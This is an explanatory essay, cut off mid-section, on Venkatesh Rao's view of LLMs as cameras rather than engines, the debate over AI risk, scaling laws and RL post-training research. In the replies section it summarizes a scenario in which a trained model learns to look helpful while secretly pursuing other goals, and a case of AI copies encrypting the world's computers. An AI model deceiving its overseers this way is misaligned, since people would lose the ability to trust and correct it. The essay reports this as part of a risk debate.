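# Venkatesh Rao's view of large language models as cameras, not engines

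## Rao's early view of AI and his case against special fear of it, 2021–2022

In *A Camera, Not an Engine* (December 2023), the essayist Venkatesh Rao argued that modern AI is an instrument for seeing structure already present in very large amounts of data. He wrote that people mistake this camera for an engine, a machine that generates things. Rao had led up to this view in two earlier essays. In 2021 he described AI as stored experience that people can add to their own, and in 2022 he argued against the belief that AI poses a fundamentally different kind of danger from other technologies.

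Rao came to the subject as an engineer, with a doctorate in systems and control from the University of Michigan. In *A Camera, Not an Engine II*, he recalls that his doctoral work concerned the engineering of space telescopes. He worked in research at Xerox until 2011 and has been a consultant and independent writer since. From 2007 to 2024 he ran the blog Ribbonfarm, which grew to 1,133 posts by him and a changing group of guests. The Berggruen Institute's *Venkatesh Rao* names "The Gervais Principle" and "The Premium Mediocre Life of Maya Millennial" as his cult successes. In October 2024 he announced on Ribbonfarm that he would retire the blog on his fiftieth birthday that November.

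Rao published the AI essays in his newsletter, which he started in 2015 as Breaking Smart, renamed Ribbonfarm Studio in 2019, and has called Contraptions since October 2024. They belong to *Mediocre Computing*, a series in which he looks for a single theory of AI, crypto, robotics and the metaverse, and to which he later added some older pieces. He admits to building wild theories on flimsy evidence, and defends the habit by saying that it often enough gives readers entertaining food for thought. He has used AI at every stage of the newsletter since September 2026, but the essays of 2021 and 2022 predate that.

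### Some terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text by training on very large amounts of text, called its training data. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, often many billions of them. Training compares the model's predictions with the text that really came next and shifts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. Training also produces a latent space, the internal space of numbers in which the model represents its data. Related things lie near each other in this space, so "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "mortgage".

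An agent is a system that pursues a goal by acting, observing the result and acting again. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend. In 2021 and 2022, the LLM Rao had in mind was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which could only write text.

### AI as artificial time

Rao published "Superhistory, Not Superintelligence" on 11 May 2021, according to his July follow-up, *Superhistory Redux*. He starts from a 2009 paper by Google researchers, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, and takes from it the rule that simple algorithms with more data beat complex algorithms with less, though he says this holds only under certain conditions. Cheap storage supplied the data, and deep learning, the training of large neural networks, supplied the simple algorithms, since a short program can digest whatever data it gets. Rao reasons that if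 computation is code plus data, the intelligence has moved from the code into the digested data.

Rao then argues that much of the data records things people did, which took years of their lives. A model trained on it therefore holds more experience, in condensed form, than any one person could live through. He suggests thinking of AI as "artificial time", or AT, and measuring it in human-equivalent years. People cannot pool their experience this way. A reader of his essay, he points out, gets his conclusions but cannot combine the raw experience behind them with their own.

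Training such a model requires the most powerful computers available, but the finished model can often run on a phone. Rao considers this difference important because it lets one person draw on centuries of experience that powerful computers have already processed.

His main example is the chess player Magnus Carlsen, who won the world title from Viswanathan Anand in 2013. Carlsen was 21 years younger, but to Rao he seemed more experienced because he had grown up playing against strong chess programs. Commentators called his style machine-like because he played on to the end in positions where human tradition would have suggested conceding. Players call a human and a computer playing as a team a "centaur", and Rao calls Carlsen a latent centaur because he carries the machine's experience in his head and needs no computer at the board. Rao writes that, measured by experience, Carlsen is perhaps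 200 years old and whoever unseats him will be 2,000.

Rao says that he made these numbers up for effect, and that he is no chess player and relies on commentary. The example illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it, because Carlsen's rivals could buy the same programs, so the programs alone cannot explain why he won. Other figures in the essay are also guesses. A town of 10,000 people might nominally live a million years across three generations, but Rao would count perhaps 230 because they all live roughly the same life. He thinks somebody could devise a systematic measure but does not offer one.

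In the same essay, Rao makes the stronger claim that AI will outgrow human data, and with it the human biases that worry AI ethicists. He bases this on AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It studied no human games, yet became better than programs that had. Rao suggests that if hiring is turned into a game that a system can play against itself, the system will soon pick surprising candidates who do superbly. But AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of its games, which the rules of Go settle. Hiring has no rules that settle whether a choice was right, and Rao does not say where they would come from. His claim is also in tension with his 2023 view that models are only as smart as their training data.

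Rao answers at length the objection that nothing here may be new, since libraries, schools and crafts already store digested experience. He thinks this is entirely wrong. Storage used to be expensive, so institutions kept only what someone had already condensed, and everything had to pass through individual human minds, which favor repetition and imitation. A fleet of self-driving cars, however, can pool its raw driving experience directly.

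In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, a thread against the belief that AI will soon advance beyond human control or understanding, Rao described the essay as an attempt at "chemistry, not alchemy". He said chemists made progress once they could study reactions without caring about gold or the elixir of life, and he wanted people to drop mystical ideas about computers in the same way. By 2023 Rao had decided that "artificial time" also seemed off, but he kept his complaint against the alchemists for longer.

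### The case against special fear

Rao set that complaint out in full in 2022, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. He begins with the fears he shares. Drones may kill more efficiently than guns, a program may misread an X-ray, a faulty software update may disable a whole fleet of Teslas, and trading algorithms may lose billions. He calls these normal engineering risks, meaning that engineers can deal with them by the methods they use elsewhere. The term covers large risks too, since his list of comparable technologies includes nuclear weapons, which he says can end the world.

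Rao rejects a "special" fear of AI, which he equates with the fear of ghosts or hell. He traces it to hyperanthropomorphism, his name for crediting AI with "super" versions of five poorly defined human traits: sentience, consciousness, intentionality, self-awareness and general intelligence. Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, he calls such talk "philosophical nonsense", meaning sentences that read smoothly but have no definite meaning. He grants that the words refer loosely to something real, and that some philosophers use them with care. He objects to their use in popular discussion, where he thinks they work like the dragons on old sea maps. A sailor who packs a spear to fight dragons may happen to find it useful against sharks.

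Rao then tries to build the best version of the fear he can. He replaces the five traits with an idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like for a bat to be a bat. There is something it is like to be a creature if it has a point of view, meaning a coherent experience of the world. Rao says outright that he is assuming this is true of every animal from about the salamander upwards.

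To consider whether a computer could also have experience, Rao imagines replacing all of a salamander's neurons, one at a time, with silicon parts that do the same job. He finds no good reason why experience must vanish along the way, or why it cannot. So he allows, for the sake of argument, that a computer might have experience, although he does not accept Strong AI, the philosophical position behind that concession.

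Rao sets two conditions for a meaningful fear of superhuman AI. There must be something it is like to be the system, and its experience must be "super", meaning in closer touch with reality than a human's in at least one respect. He complains that nearly everyone argues about the "super" part and skips the question of experience.

Rao also argues that people arrive at the idea of superintelligence by extrapolating from a quantity that is easy to count. A Go program looks more moves ahead than a person, so people call it more intelligent and extrapolate to a superintelligence. By that measure, he says, a printed bus schedule thinks a thousand moves ahead. He thinks talk of alignment makes a similar leap. Setting a thermostat to 68°F aligns a very simple machine with its owner's wishes, and nobody finds that mysterious. People then extend the word "intention" from this case to a godlike mind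 with inscrutable goals, as though the thermostat example showed that the idea of such a mind makes sense.

Rao names two ingredients through which a machine might come to have experience, situatedness and embodiment. Situatedness means that the system occupies a particular place in space and time, with a boundary between itself and everything else. Embodiment means that it consists of matter it has some stake in protecting or enlarging. A child has both, and its confused early sensations can settle into a self and a world because they are about an actual world, arranged in depth around its body.

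An LLM has neither, and Rao thinks its data cannot make up for that. He writes that the contents of the internet are not about anything in the way an infant's visual field is about the world. At most, GPT-3 might have something like a dream, with a sense of time from the order in which its data arrived but no sense of space, distance or body. He allows that such a system might still be dangerous, but in the way a deranged person with a brick is. He rates AlphaGo Zero higher because it at least had a small, orderly world to play in. To get a real candidate for special fear, someone would have to train an AI on rich, structured sensory data, scale it up in every way and wait for it to become hostile or indifferent. Rao thinks this is about as likely to succeed as an attempt to discover that ghosts are real.

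Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. Rao argues that one cannot extrapolate from "moves ahead" to a general power of mind, and the bus schedule example supports this. The step about internet data is weaker. People wrote most of that text about the world, and Rao himself describes it as a heap of recorded sensations and of strings humans produced about the world. It is certainly unlike what an infant sees, but it does not follow that the text is about nothing. Rao gives no argument for the odds on ghosts. He also assumes the step the argument depends on most, that words like "intelligence" mean nothing unless they attach to something with experience.

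### Replies, and Rao's answer

A link to the essay, *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022), appeared on 21 August 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where many members think advanced AI could kill everyone. Several readers there were puzzled that Rao had written so much about experience, which had little to do with their fears.

An unnamed commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum put that objection most carefully, arguing that a powerful enough search is dangerous even if there is nothing it is like to be a search. Suppose a computer with enormous power simulated the effects of every possible robot design and returned the one that best achieved some target. The winning design would be very good at hitting the target and at getting people to build it. Evolution is a mindless search of this kind, and it occasionally produces a deadly virus. The commenter conceded that no real computer could search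 so crudely, so a real search would need intelligence, defined as whatever lets a search succeed in fewer tries. Intelligence in this sense doesn't require experience. The commenter left open whether deep learning would ever produce much of it.

The longest reply, *Responding to 'Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism'*, came from the LessWrong user ukc10014, who had spent 18 years in financial markets. It relies on a scenario by Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, in which a company trains one model on a wide range of tasks and rewards whatever its human judges like. Such training favours long-range planning and an accurate picture of the judges, and a system with both could learn to look helpful while pursuing something else. The scenario does not require the system to have experiences. ukc10014 admitted that the evidence for it in 2022 was thin, since the failures had appeared only "in embryonic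 form" in toy settings, if at all.

The same reply included the question of whether a model that had learned about the world only through text could order flowers for a dead colleague's family, given a credit card and a web browser. The question was hypothetical in 2022, but by 2026 Rao himself was describing prompts that end up as programs running on a server. In those cases, a system without a body in his sense is acting in the world.

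Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of brain-like AI, criticized the end of the essay instead, though he said he had only skimmed it. He argued that even if Rao is right that a powerful agent needs a body, people will eventually build AI with real or simulated bodies, which would bring the danger back. He asked whether Rao believed that nobody will ever build such a system, that it would not want to crush humanity, or that it could not. Byrnes rejected the first because "never" is a very long time, and the second because nobody has solved alignment. He rejected the third because he expected engineers to eventually run something equivalent to the mind of the mathematician John von Neumann, a hundred times faster and in billions of copies.

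Byrnes's point about bodies holds whatever one thinks of LLMs, and it turns Rao's best case for the fear into a plan that somebody might carry out. Byrnes's picture of the von Neumann copies is a forecast, which he only stated here but supported in other writings. Nobody can promise a friendly system while alignment is unsolved, but that does not show that a hostile one is likely.

Rao answered in the comments under his essay. He still thought the embodied route required extremely unlikely developments, but said that any AI that completed it would therefore be a matter for normal engineering. "Aligning" it would resemble dealing with sharks or with SARS-CoV-2 at best. He also denied that agency, the power to get things done in the world, grows in proportion to computing power. He argued that a system with a hundred times the computation of a human would not be a hundred times as effective,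 because the real world resists its actions. He suspected that the benefits level off and that humans are already close to that point, which might be partly why evolution has not produced anything smarter.

Computing power plausibly does not convert neatly into power over the world, since experiments take time and other people resist. But the ceiling is a guess, and evolution is poor evidence for it. A brain has to run on what its owner can eat and fit through a birth canal, and neither limit applies to a data centre, however much electricity it uses. Rao's opponents need to show only that AI could gain a large enough advantage, not that its agency would grow in proportion to its computing power.

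One commenter argued that a person cannot seize a government largely because it takes many people, who are hard to coordinate and easy to arrest, whereas an AI can copy itself. As the mildest case, the commenter suggested that a system no cleverer than a human hacker, but working faster and in many copies, might encrypt most of the world's computers. Rao replied that everything specific in this argument fell within the history of normal engineering, like reactor meltdowns and chemical leaks. The commenter answered that humanity survives a meltdown and does something differently next time, but nobody could "just" write an incident report after a near-total loss of computing.

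The reply by ukc10014 challenges the same point. Bridges mostly fail one at a time, in one place, for reasons engineers understand, and they don't try to deceive inspectors. Of Rao's examples, trading algorithms are the most like AI because they are opaque and linked worldwide, and the 2008 crash is a reason to doubt the normal management of finance. Engineers learn from failures, but a large enough first failure might leave nobody able to learn from it. ukc10014 chose COVID-19 as a comparison, which is caused by the virus Rao had named as an example of a manageable problem. The idea that there would be no second try is an assumption, and the reply claims only that it is possible.

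Rao did not think more argument would help. He compared the dispute to one between creationists and evolutionists. He said he had written the essay to mark the limits of his own interest, and he left it to later events to show who was right.

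## The 2023 essays: AI as a camera pointed at data

In February 2023, users of Bing's new Microsoft chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, were publishing conversations in which it came across as anything from a manipulative teenager to a paranoiac. Rao (2023) had not yet tried it when he wrote *Text is All You Need*, and relied on reports and transcripts. He was interested in the users who could not help responding to it as a person. He defines personhood narrowly, as whatever leads another person to treat something as a human without pretending, and to feel treated as a human in return. Someone who talks to a volleyball with a painted face is pretending and can stop, but some of Sydney's users apparently felt real pity. Rao concludes that statistical processing of a large amount of text is enough to produce personhood in this sense, without a body, senses or consciousness. He compares it to the actor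 David Suchet's Hercule Poirot, a convincing person made from Agatha Christie's text and some physical tricks.

This definition depends on how people react, so their reactions are the right evidence for it, though early transcripts cannot show how common such reactions were. Rao also claims that a system with only text cannot doubt, which is harder to check. He reasons that doubting requires being aware that one's words may not match the world, and a system that has only words has nothing to compare them with. He found no convincing doubt in the transcripts and thought this explained Sydney's confident paranoia. Someone had suggested to him that the training data contain little doubt because people seldom express it online. He thought this explained only part of the lack of doubt, but the transcripts alone cannot show how much.

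That autumn, in *Oozy Intelligence in Slow Time*, Rao described a box of cheap electronic parts that had sat in his workshop because he could not face looking up the part numbers. ChatGPT read a photograph of the packing list and wrote the documentation for him. He pointed out that nobody would spend $30 worth of attention on a 50-cent part, but that spending 25 cents' worth might be sensible. He concluded that AI's real strength is cheap, tireless attention to detail, and that people overrate flashes of brilliance because those win prizes. He linked this to his older idea of artificial time, adding that a model also has all the time in the world for details when it runs. He suspected, too, that OpenAI was charging far less than its costs, and that the computing for his query might have cost more than the parts were worth.

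A telescope also picks up detail that people would otherwise miss, and Rao centered his December essay *A Camera, Not an Engine* on comparing AI to such an instrument.

### Discovery and invention

Rao begins by rejecting the word "machine". He thinks modern AI is something people discovered, and that the racks of chips used to train it are instruments of discovery like the James Webb Space Telescope. The telescope collects infrared light that was already there, and image-processing software adds false color so that people can see it. In Rao's comparison, the training data correspond to the sky and the model to the software. He says that whatever seems magical in the output was mostly already in the input.

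Critics sometimes call LLMs "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without understanding them. Rao accepts the description but doesn't consider it an insult. He thinks people are stochastic parrots too, and that intelligent behavior requires nothing more.

He lists the mechanisms of modern AI among ten advances that he considers discoveries. The others are the ideas of Leibniz, information theory, computability theory, cellular automata, computational complexity, fractal geometry, public-key cryptography, programmable cryptography and quantum computing. He leaves out the whole history of physical computers, which he groups with steam engines and airplanes. He also leaves out "Good Old-Fashioned AI", an older approach in which programmers wrote rules for the computer to follow. It seems to him almost a meaningless accident that modern AI descends partly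 from this approach.

Rao makes this division because the results of modern AI seem far too rich for the few simple operations behind them, chiefly the multiplication of large tables of numbers. Rule-based programs needed vastly more code, ingeniously put together, and handled far less data. He compares modern AI to the Mandelbrot set, a shape whose endlessly intricate edges come from repeating one short formula, z² + c. He suggests that people mistake such discoveries for inventions because an invention feels optional, whereas a discovery can't be undone.

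Attention, the mechanism by which an LLM weighs the earlier words in a text, may not belong on Rao's list of discoveries. Engineers designed it, and one reader noted under the essay that newer designs replace it with something else. If those work about as well, the discovery is that many simple designs succeed with enough data, which is closer to what Rao goes on to argue.

### What the title inverts

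Rao reversed the title of *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), in which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that financial economics had changed the markets it set out to analyze. MacKenzie's best-known example is the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, which the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. A call option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price up to a certain date. The formula calculates what that right should cost from the current share price, the fixed price, the time left, the interest rate on a riskless loan and how much the share price tends to fluctuate.

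At first, option prices fitted the formula only roughly, and the fit was worse on the new Chicago options exchange than it had been in New York. According to MacKenzie's *An Equation and Its Worlds* (2003), Black sold traders sheets of the formula's prices, which they used to find options that were expensive compared with others on the same share. They sold these and bought the cheaper ones. Their trades lowered the high prices and raised the low ones, moving the market towards the formula, and by the late 1970s the remaining differences were too small to matter economically.

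The formula also changed the conditions of trading. Black and Scholes had assumed that traders could buy shares entirely with borrowed money, which American rules prohibited. Options dealers later received an exemption, as long as they kept their shareholdings close to the amounts calculated with the formula.

The fit between the formula and market prices became worse again after the crash of October 1987, which MacKenzie offers as evidence against the view that Black and Scholes had simply found the right price and traders took a while to learn it. On the formula's assumption about how share prices move, a fall that large had a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰. MacKenzie doesn't claim that every formula could have become true through use, since one that gave half the proper price would have lost its users money. Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, uses the same crash to argue that the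 model never became self-fulfilling, because the financial world never fitted the theory behind it. MacKenzie also accepts that the crash showed one of the theory's main assumptions to be false. But Rao's comparison only requires that prices moved towards the formula in the 1970s, which they could have done even though that assumption was false.

Rao argues that AI is a camera that sees things, though people mistake it for an engine that generates them. MacKenzie describes the opposite mistake, in which people think a theory is a camera that records the market when it is actually an engine that changes it.

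The inversion is inexact because MacKenzie and Rao use "engine" differently. MacKenzie adapted the phrase from the economist Milton Friedman, for whom an engine was a tool for analyzing the world. MacKenzie used the word for a force that alters what it depicts, while Rao uses it for a machine that produces things. A model could therefore be a camera in Rao's sense and an engine in MacKenzie's. For instance, it might only reveal patterns in old hiring records but still change whom companies hire once they act on those patterns. Rao does not discuss this possibility. He does speculate that economics and AI are mirror images in some deeper way, and that adding an economic theory to AI might be the way to give it agency.

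### Intelligence as a property of data

Rao calls intelligence a latent property of data, which training makes explicit. He writes that it is becoming clear that models are only as smart as their training data, and that beyond a certain point the details of training hardly matter. For the second claim he cites a Twitter thread that attributed the differences between leading models to their data. (The next section covers more direct evidence from 2024 onwards.) More tentatively, he suggests that an intelligence may be no more than a kind of hash, a short code that identifies a much larger pile of data.

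Rao finds this exciting because human language is only one of many kinds of data. He claims that any data with a coherent source could become an intelligence that people can relate to. He imagines a model of solar flares and sunspots that would let people ask the Sun where it might flare next, and a model of the oceans that would let ships talk to currents. A model of history might predict the future of whole societies, like the fictional science in Isaac Asimov's novels.

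This conflates the ability to predict flares with the ability to talk about them. A model might well learn to predict flares from records of past ones, but those records contain no conversation. To talk about its predictions, it would need human language from another source, and people would then be relating mainly to that language.

Another reader objected that data have no meaning apart from the choices of whoever recorded them. If someone notes only whether each of five people is upright or upside down, the result is a string of five letters that omits nearly everything else about them. This objection weakens the idea that intelligence simply lies in the data, but it fits the camera metaphor quite well, since a photographer also decides where to point the lens and what to leave out of the frame.

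In 2022 Rao dismissed internet data as a "junk-heap" that was not coherently about the world. In 2023 he takes nearly the opposite view, writing that people can use a model trained on human language and images to learn about the parts of the universe the data came from. He doesn't mention the change, and he even refers to the 2022 essay with approval.

In 2022 Rao asked whether internet data could give a model a point of view of its own, and in 2023 he asked what people can learn by looking through the model. A telescope can show real galaxies without experiencing anything, so he can consistently keep his conclusion that an LLM has no point of view. But he cannot keep his original reason for it, that the data is not about anything, because then there would be nothing to see through the camera.

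### Does a parameter count measure the data?

Rao's most testable claim is that the number in a model's name, such as "7B" for 7 billion parameters, is a measure of the dataset. Nobody could sensibly train a 7B model on a text of 50 words, and 7 billion parameters might not be enough to hold a hundred internets. So he suggests reading "7B parameter model" the way one reads "6 foot tape measure".

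The comparison slightly weakens the claim, because knowing that the tape is six feet long isn't enough to know the length of the table.

Still, we could estimate the size of a dataset from a parameter count if developers always paired the two in the same way, and in 2022 there was a rule for doing so. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They found that developers should double the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words in the training data) whenever they double the number of parameters. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, clearly beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same computing budget because it trained on four times as much data. Chinchilla used 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 for each parameter, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)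 gives that ratio as the usual rule of thumb. By this rule, a model with 7 billion parameters should train on 140 billion tokens.

Developers have departed from the rule in both directions. GPT-3 was trained on only one or two tokens per parameter. Meta reported training both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens. This is more than 90 times what the rule recommends for the smaller model and about ten times for the larger one, in line with the tenfold excess that *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) describes.

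| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3, larger | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | about 210 |
| Llama 3, smaller | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | about 1,900 |

Chinchilla has the same number of parameters as the larger Llama but was trained on a very different amount of data. The two Llamas were trained on the same amount of data, though they differ greatly in size. A model with 7 billion parameters could have been trained on anything from roughly 10 billion tokens, at GPT-3's ratio of tokens to parameters, to 13 trillion, at the smaller Llama's. Developers deliberately go far beyond the rule because a small model is cheap to run after training. The rule is a guide to spending a training budget and doesn't identify the point at which a model can't absorb more data.

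Part of Rao's claim survives in the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model and dataset became, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. For a model of fixed size, more data shrinks only the last term, so the error can never fall below E + A/N^α. Size therefore limits how much a model can take from its data, as the length of a tape limits what it can measure, although the model approaches its limit gradually. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites a finding that higher-quality data calls for fewer tokens per parameter, so a model's ideal size depends on the quality of its data as well as the quantity.

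More broadly, Rao hoped to measure data by the kind of AI that people can build from it, rather than in bytes. One of his readers pointed to DataComp, a project that comes close. It keeps the model and the training budget fixed, varies the data, and compares how well the resulting models perform. This does measure datasets, but by performance, and it works only because the number of parameters stays the same.

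### Computational reality and caring

Rao thinks that people who point large arrays of chips at huge piles of data are looking at something more basic than language. He calls it computational reality and places it between objective reality, made of matter and spacetime, and subjective reality, made of minds and stories. It consists of the ways information connects pieces of matter across space and time, and the ways matter preserves information. He describes this as a kind of memory that all matter has, living or not, and so in his view a trained model shows the universe remembering its own past.

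He adds that he has no idea whether his definition is coherent, and that it may be only "a meaningless bit of mediocre poetry". His one piece of practical support is that, from what he has heard, less of the effort in AI chips goes into multiplying numbers than into getting them to the right place in memory at the right time. But that is a fact about how engineers build computers, and it would be equally true if matter in general had no memory.

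At the end of the December essay, Rao suggests that caring is what remains to humans once text can produce personhood. In February he had thought it was the ability to doubt. Each person cares about a region of space and time that contains their own body and interests, with connections to things further away, and this pattern of caring makes their experience their own. He adapts Descartes to say that we care, therefore we are. He calls this the seed of a thought, and leaves open whether people can keep caring in the same way once they have seen computational reality.

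### What happens to the dangerous agent

This view leaves little room for the AI that many people fear. Rao had argued at length against a special fear of AI in 2022, but here he gives superintelligence only a short passage. He accepts that something extreme might happen when enough computing power gathers in one place, as it does when enough matter gathers to form a black hole. But he calls superintelligence an "anthropomorphic extrapolation" of human self-importance, and thinks identifying it with such an event makes about as much sense as calling a black hole God. In the autumn essay, he had similarly written that talk of superintelligence and alignment both flatters and frightens people. Neither remark is an argument about risk, since people can have vain reasons for believing something true.

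The camera metaphor itself probably does more to make readers set the fear aside. A reader who sees AI as a kind of telescope will stop wondering what it wants, since nobody wonders that about a telescope. But Rao has argued only about where a model's output comes from. A reader could accept all of this and still worry about a program that uses the output to decide what to do next, as the agents in his 2026 sequel do.

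In a comment under the essay, a researcher who had worked on Google's image generators Parti and Imagen deeply agreed that such models are a kind of camera, and said they often described using them as "drawing from the zeitgeist". But the researcher argued that a large LLM supplies mainly perception and knowledge, and that Rao had left out something else intelligence requires, a loop in which a system acts on the world, observes the result and changes its behavior.

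The commenter also thought that algorithms matter more than Rao allows. Parti builds an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it, whereas Imagen starts from random noise and gradually removes it. When asked for forest animals, Parti tended to produce real ones, such as deer and foxes, while Imagen tended to produce hybrids. This is an informal observation, and the commenter doesn't say whether the two models were trained on the same pictures. The commenter conceded that many such differences disappear as data and parameters increase, which is close to Rao's own position.

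The sharper disagreement was over whether a model can get beyond its data. The researcher would push a model further and further from anything it had seen in training. It eventually broke down, but by then it had "got out of its data shackles". *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), the paper on the image model Parti, calls this "growing the cherry tree". A user extends a prompt in small steps, watches how the model responds, and then picks the best images. The paper acknowledges this selection and warns that its most impressive examples are not typical of the model's first attempts. Such images can show that a model can combine familiar things in unfamiliar ways, but not how reliably it does so.

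## Can a model show more than its data holds? Evidence from 2024 to 2026

Rao suggested in 2023 that models may already be about as smart as their training data could make them. He noted that such a ceiling would depress or reassure people who think of AI as something that can keep growing beyond its data. How much this ceiling would limit AI depends on what he means. On a narrow reading, a model shows only what its training text contains. On a wide reading, it reveals structure in reality that the text reflects, including structure none of the writers noticed.

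A correct result that nobody had written down would count against the narrow reading if "contains" means that somebody wrote it. If the word also covers whatever follows logically from the text, almost nothing could count against that reading, because nearly all of ordinary mathematics follows from axioms that fit on a page.

The wide reading would be less plausible if models trained on different records of the same world found unrelated structure in them. Agreement between models would support it only weakly, since similar training text or similar designs could also produce agreement. A better test is to have a model predict something about the world that no text records, and then measure it. Researchers can run this test on one subject at a time, but no number of successes would confirm the reading in general.

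### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

After a model has learned from text, developers now usually train it further by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. In a common version, each attempt's score is the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's rewards. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that every score is zero if all the attempts fail, so the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn.

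This training adds no human text, only the model's own attempts and the checker's results. If it produces new abilities, that is evidence against the narrow reading and in favor of Rao's 2021 hope that self-play would free AI from human data.

To find out, researchers count how many problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give the formula for a problem that the model solves with probability p on each try:

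chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 1% of its tries has a 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%, chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent tries. If training raises its first-try rate to 50%, the model will seem much better to someone who asks once, but the old model would probably have found the answer within 256 tries. Training may therefore have made the model more reliable at something it could already do.

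The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model can't solve a problem when it occasionally can. By the same formula, a model with a 0.1% success rate has only a 23% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries.

### Sharpening or new ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama on mathematics, and made similar comparisons on programming and visual problems. The trained models did better on the first try, but the base models, which lacked this training, overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 tries.

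A model that guesses 128 times might reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning on the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 that it answered correctly in less than 5% of attempts. For 24 of these, at least one attempt used valid reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning only helps a model find solutions it could already produce. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) also supports this conclusion, since a better method of sampling answers from a base model nearly matched reinforcement learning without further training.

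A month after Yue and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time, using measures to keep its answers varied, and argued that it could solve problems the base model missed even after a great many tries. Their best evidence came from logic puzzles that the base model was bad at.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the ProRL paper, then tested ProRL with up to 16,384 tries per question. Much of ProRL's advantage was sharpening. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, ProRL got 96% right on the first try and its base model 12%, but with 2,048 tries both reached 100%. Across 3,404 questions, a later version of ProRL solved 48 that the base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Some of these differences will be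 due to chance, because a model that very rarely solves a question may or may not solve it in a given set of tries. But on three kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead however many tries both models had, so the training seems to have added something there.

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation for the losses. If a model solves a problem once in eight training attempts, its success rate is probably high enough that it would almost always solve it within 256 tries. More training on that problem cannot widen the range of problems the model can solve, but it does make the model repeat its most common solutions and produce fewer of the rarer ones it may need elsewhere. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, penalizing the failures, the model solved more of the difficult problems in 256 tries than its base model did. Their full method raised the 256-try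 score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems out of 30. A fall in the overall score can therefore hide real gains, which weakens the inference that Yue and colleagues drew from it.

Cai and colleagues got a larger gain by adding a teacher. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered their models' 256-try scores by an average of 0.5 percentage points. When they also gave the models about 20 worked solutions in each of three rounds, the scores rose 9.8 points above the base models' scores. This agrees with the narrow reading, because the new methods came from new text.

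Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a model without a teacher. They turned an old Flash game about sorting robots into puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so no model could have read the solutions. At first, a 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 tries at each. Sun and colleagues rewarded it for each test its program passed, and later only for passing all of them. For about 450 steps of this later stage it almost never succeeded, and then its success rate on puzzles it had not trained on quickly rose to 100%. In other tests, which used simulations of bouncing balls, trained models could combine skills they had learned separately, but they did badly when a problem called for a different kind of solution.

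Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe provide the cleanest evidence in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), because they knew everything in the model's training data. They trained a model from scratch on rules for replacing strings of letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within a fixed output length. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries each, but after reinforcement learning 16 tries were usually enough. The model had learned to replace "bae" with "a" directly, a shortcut that combines two rules and never appeared as a step in its training data. The base model already knew both rules, but on the hard problems, applying rules one at a time took more output than the limit allowed.

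So the narrow reading is wrong if it means that a model can only repeat procedures from its training text. It remains plausible if it means only that the text must supply the parts, although Sun and colleagues' puzzles show that the checker's verdicts can do much to help a model combine them. All of these models are small by current standards, and the experiments cannot show what the limit would be for the largest ones.

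### Do separate models find the same structure?

The wide reading predicts that models trained separately will form similar pictures of the world. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested something close to this with models that turn a passage of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Two such models usually give the same passage completely different numbers. Jha and colleagues trained a translator between them on a million passages for each model, with none in common. The training goals were for the translated embeddings to look like the second model's own and for translating them back to recover the originals.

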